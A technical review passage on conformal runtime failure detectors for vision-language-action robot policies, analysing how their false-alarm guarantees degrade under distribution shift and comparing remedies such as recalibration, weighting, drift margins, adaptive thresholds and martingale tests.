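*SAFE* calibrates its band on some tasks and tests it on others. For each of five combinations of policy and test environment, it plots the share of successful runs that raised no alarm against α. If the guarantee carried over to the test tasks, this share would be at least 1 − α. The share stayed close to 1 − α for OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks and for a reproduction of the π₀ model in the SimplerEnv simulator. It fell below 1 − α for π₀ and π₀-FAST on LIBERO and for π₀-FAST on a real robot, so the false alarm rate exceeded α. None of the competing scores stayed close to 1 − α in all five combinations either.

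The two good results are weaker evidence than they look because they come from a single random division of the tasks, and a different division could have given different results. This one left three unseen tasks on LIBERO and one for each of the two robots in SimplerEnv.

Seven calibration tasks are too few to support a strict guarantee for a new task, even if the tasks are exchangeable. Successful runs of the same task resemble each other, so the task is the natural unit to count. With one success from each of the seven LIBERO tasks used for calibration, the lowest false alarm rate a finite threshold can guarantee on a new task is 1/8, or 12.5%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 tasks. The calibration tasks must also be separate from those used to train the score, but *SAFE* used the same tasks for both.

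*SAFE* still uses the band as a principled way to choose a threshold, but on a new task α only sets the detector's sensitivity. One result also suggests that some alarms respond to the task or the starting scene. With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first time step, before the robot had done much that could go wrong. If the starting scene triggers the alarm, successful runs that begin the same way will trigger it too.

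Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used even fewer calibration tasks in *FailureSpot*, training and calibrating their detector on three LIBERO tasks and testing it on the other seven. They had only 60 runs for calibration, of which about 32 to 49 would have succeeded at the policies' average success rates. Their lowest setting, α = 0.02, requires at least 49 successful runs just to set the width of the band, so its guarantee is doubtful even for the three tasks used for calibration.

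The results for the unseen tasks include the area under the ROC curve and the balanced accuracy over individual time steps, but no false alarm rate for whole runs at a stated α. Accuracy per time step can be close to 100% even if every successful run sets off an alarm.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't test the guarantee either, because it measures only whether failures score higher than successes. If a new task adds 10 to every score, the ranking is unchanged, but an old threshold may now flag every run. The measure does indicate whether the score remains useful on new tasks:

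| Detector | Policy and setting | Area, familiar tasks | Area, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, summing | average of four simulated settings | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| *SAFE*, summing | π₀-FAST, real robot | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| *SAFE*, recurrent | π₀-FAST, real robot | 77.3% | 58.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, simple network | π₀, LIBERO | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, simple network | π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 90.8% | 82.6% |
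| Ma and colleagues, simple network | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 50.6% | 50.3% |

The averages in simulation fell only slightly, but on the real robot the scores lost more than half their advantage over guessing. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common. A new threshold could restore the false alarm rate on the real robot, but the monitor would still miss many failures.

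Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found signs of such misses when they tested the same kind of detector on a real robot with clutter, new objects, different lighting and other changes. They averaged F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures caught, over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. With π₀ as the policy, the detector scored 0.41, while an alarm that sounded in every run scored 0.73. Any detector that caught all the failures would have scored at least 0.73, so this one must have missed some. The average doesn't show how far the false alarm rate departed from any particular α, or how many of the misses were due to drift.

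## Methods that keep part of the guarantee under drift

Every remedy for drift replaces exchangeability with something the designer must supply, such as new runs, knowledge of what changed, or a limit on how much it changed.

### Calibrating again in each setting

The most direct remedy is to collect successful runs in the new setting and compute a new threshold from them. Xu and colleagues call the result a setting-dependent band. This band restores the full guarantee if later runs in that setting are exchangeable with the collected ones and the monitor can identify which setting it is in.

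In the crumpled-towel test, 29 of 50 runs succeeded. Xu and colleagues used 4 of these successes to compute the reference curve and 13 to set the band's width, which left 12 for a test set of 20 runs.

The team could have used the new runs more efficiently by taking the reference curve and modulation function from the ordinary towel runs. They could then have used all 17 new successes to set the width, lowering the guaranteed false alarm rate from 7.1% to 1/18, or 5.6%. In the spill task with the green towel, they split 20 new successes into 6 and 14. Using all 20 to set the width would have lowered the guaranteed rate to 1/21, or 4.8%, which meets the target.

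A new setting therefore requires at least 19 successes at α = 0.05. If the robot succeeds in 58% of its runs, as with the crumpled towel, collecting 19 successes takes about 33 attempts, and ten such settings would take about 330.

The new bands worked better than the old ones for most scores, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each band had only 20 test runs. The crumpled-towel test had 12 successes, so one more false alarm would raise the measured false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points.

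If a robot can't identify its current setting, its monitor can use the same reference curve and modulation function in every setting, with the highest of the calibrated multipliers. The false alarm rate then stays at or below α in each calibrated setting, but the monitor catches fewer failures in the settings that needed a lower multiplier.

Recalibration also can't repair a score that has become less informative. Suppose the deviation R has a standard deviation of 1 in both successful and failed runs, and the threshold flags 5% of successes and misses 5% of failures. If drift raises R by 1 in successes only, recalibration raises the threshold by 1 too. False alarms return to 5%, but the miss rate rises to 26%.

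### Weighting the old runs

If the new conditions already occurred in the calibration data but have become more common, the designer can reuse the old runs by giving more weight to those that resemble current conditions, as in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019). Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs X changes, while the distribution of the outcome Y for any given X stays the same. For a monitor, X could be the lighting at the start of a run and Y the run's deviation R.

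The weight w(x) is the probability of condition x now, divided by its probability during calibration. If night runs made up 10% of the calibration runs and make up 40% now, each night run has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each day run has weight 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The threshold for a new run then comes from these steps:

1. Add up the weights of all calibration runs and of the new run.
2. Divide each weight by this total to get each run's share.
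3. Sort the calibration runs by R and add up their shares, starting from the smallest R, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The R at which this happens is the multiplier q.
4. If the sum never reaches 1 − α, set q to infinity.

Equal weights give the ordinary conformal rule. If the weights are exact, the false alarm rate under the new conditions is at most α, averaged over calibration sets as before.

Strictly, the weights should compare the conditions of *successful* runs, because calibration uses only those. But if the success rate in each condition hasn't changed, the weights for successful runs differ from those for all runs only by a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that this factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The designer can therefore count day and night runs without knowing which ones succeeded.

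Suppose there are 99 successful calibration runs, 90 by day and 9 by night, with a total weight of 96. A new night run brings the total to 100 and holds 4% of it, which leaves 1% of the allowed 5% for calibration runs above the threshold. Each night run holds 4% and each day run 0.67%, so at most one day run can lie above the threshold. A separate threshold for night would need 19 successful night runs. The weighted threshold can be set with only 9 because it bounds only the average rate over day and night, and the rate at night alone may exceed 5%.

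The new run's weight can make a finite threshold impossible. If 99 calibration runs have weight 1 and the new run has weight 6, the new run has 6/105, or 5.7%, of the total weight. The calibration runs have only 94.3%, less than the required 95%, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor raises no alarm during that run, whatever the robot does. A monitor calibrated on failures, to bound misses, would instead raise an alarm on every such run. In this example, the threshold is finite only if the new run's weight is at most about 5.2. Heavier weights belong to conditions that were rare during calibration, so the monitor raises no alarms in the conditions where the old data are least informative.

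Weighting also makes the threshold more variable. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about as stable a threshold, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the 99 day and night runs, this is 96²/184, or about 50.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the exact weights. At a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it, averaged over 5,000 random splits. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the shift. Their coverage varied more from split to split than that of ordinary intervals without the shift, but no more than the smaller effective sample size would explain.

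In practice the weights are unknown, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p). Average coverage was 91.0%, both with logistic regression and with a random forest. This was an easy test, because the inputs had only five variables and the team had created exactly the form of shift that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which makes its weight infinite, so the team limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

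A classifier can often tell new camera images from old ones with near certainty. If every new image shows a green towel and no old image does, the old runs all get weight zero and weighting fails. But if only the mix of a few known conditions has changed, the designer doesn't need to compute weights from the images. Tibshirani and colleagues show that when a shift in a simple variable causes the shift in a complicated one, the ratio for the simple variable is enough. The designer can then count day and night runs instead of comparing millions of pixels, provided that night images look the same as before.

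Angelopoulos and colleagues use similar weights for *label shift*, where the proportions of outcomes change but the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. A monitor calibrated only on successes or only on failures doesn't need this correction.

The weighted guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a stricter level at which the guarantee holds, with a chosen confidence, for one particular calibration set. Simple versions of such a bound depend on the largest possible weight and can be extremely cautious. In one of the paper's examples, the weight is about 21 for a small group of cases and 0.99 for all others, which implies that the group grew from roughly 0.05% of cases to 1%. A bound that scales with the largest weight effectively makes the calibration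 set 21 times smaller, whereas the effective-sample-size formula would shrink it by less than a quarter.

### Leaving a margin for drift

A designer who doesn't know what will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much. The previous section showed that the false alarm rate is at most α + d, where d is the total variation distance between old and new successful runs. If d is at most a *shift budget* b, calibrating at α − b instead of α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, whatever form the drift takes. To bound misses, the designer calibrates on failures at ε − b.

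The minimum number of calibration runs rises from 1/α − 1 to 1/(α − b) − 1. The margin also costs detections even if no drift occurs. The last column of this table uses the same bell curves as before, with a 5% miss rate at the ordinary threshold:

| Budget b | Calibration level for α = 0.05 | Minimum successful runs | Miss rate without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 33 | 8% |
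| 0.03 | 0.02 | 49 | 11% |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.05 or more | none | no finite threshold | 100% |

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed the general method, which also handles other measures of distance between distributions, in *Robust Validation* (2020). Yiqi Zhao and colleagues apply the method to forecasts of robot and aircraft motion in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They calibrate either the error in a rule's predicted robustness or a band around the predicted motion over the whole horizon. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same kind of correction for rules written in spatio-temporal logic.

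Zhao and colleagues build the band from one maximum over the scaled prediction errors at all future steps, like the run-level deviation R. This matters even more under drift, because dividing α by the number of steps would have required the budget to be smaller than each step's share. With α = 0.2 and 13 steps, that share is only 0.015.

In their main test, a simulated Franka arm moved a small box to a target and had to carry it slowly past a human inspector. To create drift, the team shifted the square region where the box could start by 1 centimetre in each of two directions. They used α = 0.2 and 1,500 calibration runs, and estimated the distance at 0.051 for the robustness errors and up to 0.076 for the bands. Over 50 repetitions, the true robustness stayed above the limits derived from the bands in more than the required 80% of runs.

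This doesn't show that the bands needed the margin. In a simpler example, where an aircraft's altitude was slightly noisier than during calibration, the band methods reached 80% even without the margin because they were already conservative. The method that calibrates robustness directly reached 80% only with the margin.

Choosing the budget is the main difficulty. To check the theory, Zhao and colleagues estimated the distances from 800 runs of each kind, far more new runs than a fresh calibration would need. In practice, they suggest treating the budget as a tuning parameter, but the guarantee does not cover drift that exceeds the tuned budget.

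Sometimes the designer can calculate a budget from the cause of the drift. The old and new starting squares each measure 20 by 20 centimetres and overlap on 90.25% of their area, so the distributions of starting positions are 0.0975 apart. If everything after the start works as before, the distributions of whole runs are at most that far apart. The team kept only runs that placed the box successfully, which could change the figure slightly. With α = 0.2, this budget leaves a calibration level of about 0.10. With α = 0.05, it leaves no finite threshold, even though the starting square moved only a centimetre in each direction.

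A designer can also assume that no event has become more than B times as likely as it was during calibration. Calibrating at α/B then keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. For B = 2 and α = 0.05, the level is 0.025, which requires 39 successful runs. Unlike b, B never reduces the level to zero, but the assumption excludes any condition that never occurred during calibration.

### Adjusting the threshold after each run

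Gibbs and Candès propose a method that needs no limit on the drift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It replaces the fixed α with a working level aₜ, which goes down after each error and up after each correct result. For false alarms, t counts successful runs, and the update is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the t-th successful run set off an alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the level reacts. With α = γ = 0.05, each false alarm lowers the level by 0.0475, which raises the threshold. Each success without an alarm raises the level by 0.0025. At or below zero the monitor never raises an alarm, and at or above 1 it always does.

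After T successful runs, the share of false alarms differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

To prove this, we add up all the updates, which gives

share of false alarms − α = (a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T on the right-hand side.

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because the monitor's behaviour pushes it back whenever it goes below 0 or above 1. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows.

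With a₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 successful runs is 1/50, or 0.02, so the share of those runs that set off a false alarm must lie between 3% and 7%. The upper limit can be tightened to 5.2%, however conditions drift, because a₁ − aₜ₊₁ can't exceed 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and 0.10/50 = 0.002.

This guarantee is weaker, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, because it covers only the average over the stream of data. It places no useful limit on a short stretch. For example, an improved policy could lower the scores so much that the level climbs close to 1 before false alarms become common. If the old conditions then return, more than 20 successful runs in a row can set off alarms before the level reaches zero.

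The average false-alarm rate can also look right while the monitor is useless. Suppose drift makes every new success score higher than all 99 calibration runs. The threshold is finite only when the level is at least 0.01, and any successful run then sets off an alarm. The alarm lowers the level to about −0.04, and the threshold stays infinite for the next 19 successes. The monitor raises false alarms in exactly one successful run in 20, as intended, but it can't catch any failure while the threshold is infinite. To avoid this, the designer also has to add recent runs to the calibration set.

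With few calibration runs, the monitor can stop raising alarms even without drift. With 19 runs, the threshold is finite only if the level is at least 0.05. One false alarm at that level lowers it to 0.0025, so the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor raises no alarms until 19 more runs have succeeded. A step size of 0.005 makes these jumps ten times smaller, but the level takes longer to adjust to real drift.

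The update requires knowing whether a flagged run would have succeeded, which the operator can't observe after stopping it. If the operator records every stopped run as a failure, eₜ is always zero. The level then rises by 0.0025 after each recorded success and reaches 1 after 380 of them, when the monitor starts stopping every run. The operator could instead update only on runs selected in advance to continue despite an alarm. If one run in ten is selected and 90% of runs succeed, 1,000 updates take about 11,000 runs.

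This method is better suited to bands around predicted motion, because a car can detect within seconds whether a pedestrian stayed inside the band, and nobody has to judge what would have happened without an alarm. Xu and colleagues mention that adjusting α during operation could improve their failure detector, but they did not test it.

### Varying the training and calibration runs on purpose

Rajaprakash and colleagues try to anticipate the drift. Their method, SAFECAST, adds *contrast sets* to the *SAFE* detector's data. These are runs in which the team changed the scene or reworded the instruction. In simulation, they placed extra objects on the table that didn't affect the task, or had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each instruction. On the real robot, they also changed backgrounds and objects. The policy repeats the task under each change, so its movements may differ too.

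Contrast runs can enter the training of the score, the calibration of the band, or both. The team compared these options with the original *SAFE* detector under new conditions. The table gives F1, again averaged over α from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Policy and setting | Alarm in every run | *SAFE* | Contrast runs in training | In calibration | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
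| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The gains are small in simulation and larger on the real robot. But with π₀ there, even the best version scored well below an alarm that sounds in every run. At α = 0.9, the full method's F1 was 0.67, still below that alarm's.

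Contrast runs in the calibration set can make detection worse at the low values of α that an operator would normally choose. For π₀ on the real robot at α = 0.05, F1 was 0.15 for *SAFE*, 0.13 with contrast runs in calibration only, 0.41 with them in training only, and 0.24 with both. This is probably because successes under changed conditions have higher scores and raise the threshold, which should reduce false alarms but also lets more failures through. Averaging F1 over α up to 0.9 hides much of the drop at low α.

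The team also measured the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, using only the points that the tested values of α produced. The resulting areas are not comparable with the usual ones, in which guessing scores 0.5, because a method that raises an alarm in every run scores 0 here. The full method scored higher than *SAFE* in all four settings. Three of the gains were statistically significant after the team corrected for making 12 comparisons, but the largest, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, was not.

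Adding further changes, such as different lighting and table textures, to the extra objects and paraphrases generally made results worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues conclude from the highest F1 for each policy that combining visual and language changes works best. For π₀ in simulation, however, the area was 0.28 with the combination and 0.47 with visual changes alone.

The SAFECAST team states that the method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary drift. A weaker bound holds for runs that are exchangeable with the contrast runs. For π₀ on the real robot, the calibration data contained 14 ordinary successes and 9 contrast successes. If all 23 set the width of the band, the threshold at α = 0.05 is their highest deviation. A new contrast success can exceed that threshold only if it deviates more than all nine earlier contrast successes, so its false alarm probability is at most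 1/10. With π₀-FAST there were 12 contrast successes, so the bound is 1/13, or 7.7%. Neither bound covers the new tasks, unfamiliar objects and other stronger changes in the team's real-robot tests.

Contrast runs can also reduce the real data needed to train the score. A score trained on π₀ in simulation, with a band calibrated on real contrast runs, had an average F1 of 0.52 on the real robot. Training and calibrating on the smaller set of real runs gave 0.48.

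### Testing exchangeability during operation

An operator can also test whether runs are still exchangeable as new ones arrive. One such test uses a *conformal martingale*, which tracks the imaginary money won or lost by betting against exchangeability. Each new successful run gets a p-value, which is the share of runs so far, including the new one, with an R at least as high as the new run's. If the runs are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new run is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit.

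To detect rising scores, the bet should pay when p is small. One suitable rule starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 / (2√p).

This factor averages exactly 1 over all values of p between 0 and 1, and slightly less over a finite number of ranks. A run that scores higher than all 99 before it has p = 0.01 and multiplies the capital by 5. An average run, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71.

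If a capital starts at 1 and can't grow on average, the probability that it *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If the operator treats a capital of 100 as a warning, the chance of a false warning is therefore at most 1%, however long the test runs. Starting from a capital of 1, three record scores in a row around the hundredth run would be enough for a warning. With several hundred old runs for comparison, the test would take about a dozen successful runs to detect a rise of one standard deviation in R. That is far fewer than the 740 runs needed to estimate the new alarm probabilities to within 5 percentage points, because the test only has to detect a change.

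The test doesn't limit how long drift can go unnoticed. While conditions are stable, this bet typically loses about 18% of its capital per run. After 100 such runs, a few billionths of the starting capital remain, and detecting the same rise then takes more than 50 runs. The operator can regularly restart the test with a capital of 1, but each restart has its own 1% chance of a false warning.

A warning also doesn't correct the threshold, so the operator still needs new calibration runs or one of the other remedies. A bet on small p-values can't detect falling scores, and if scores fall in failed runs, misses become more likely. Detecting that drop requires a second test on the R values of failures, which will be slow if the robot rarely fails.

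Rising scores may also go undetected if the monitor stops the runs that have them, so the operator should again use runs selected in advance to continue despite an alarm. The operator can also test a measurement taken from the first camera image of every run, before any alarm can stop it. That test doesn't require the run's outcome, but it may also detect harmless changes, such as a repainted wall.
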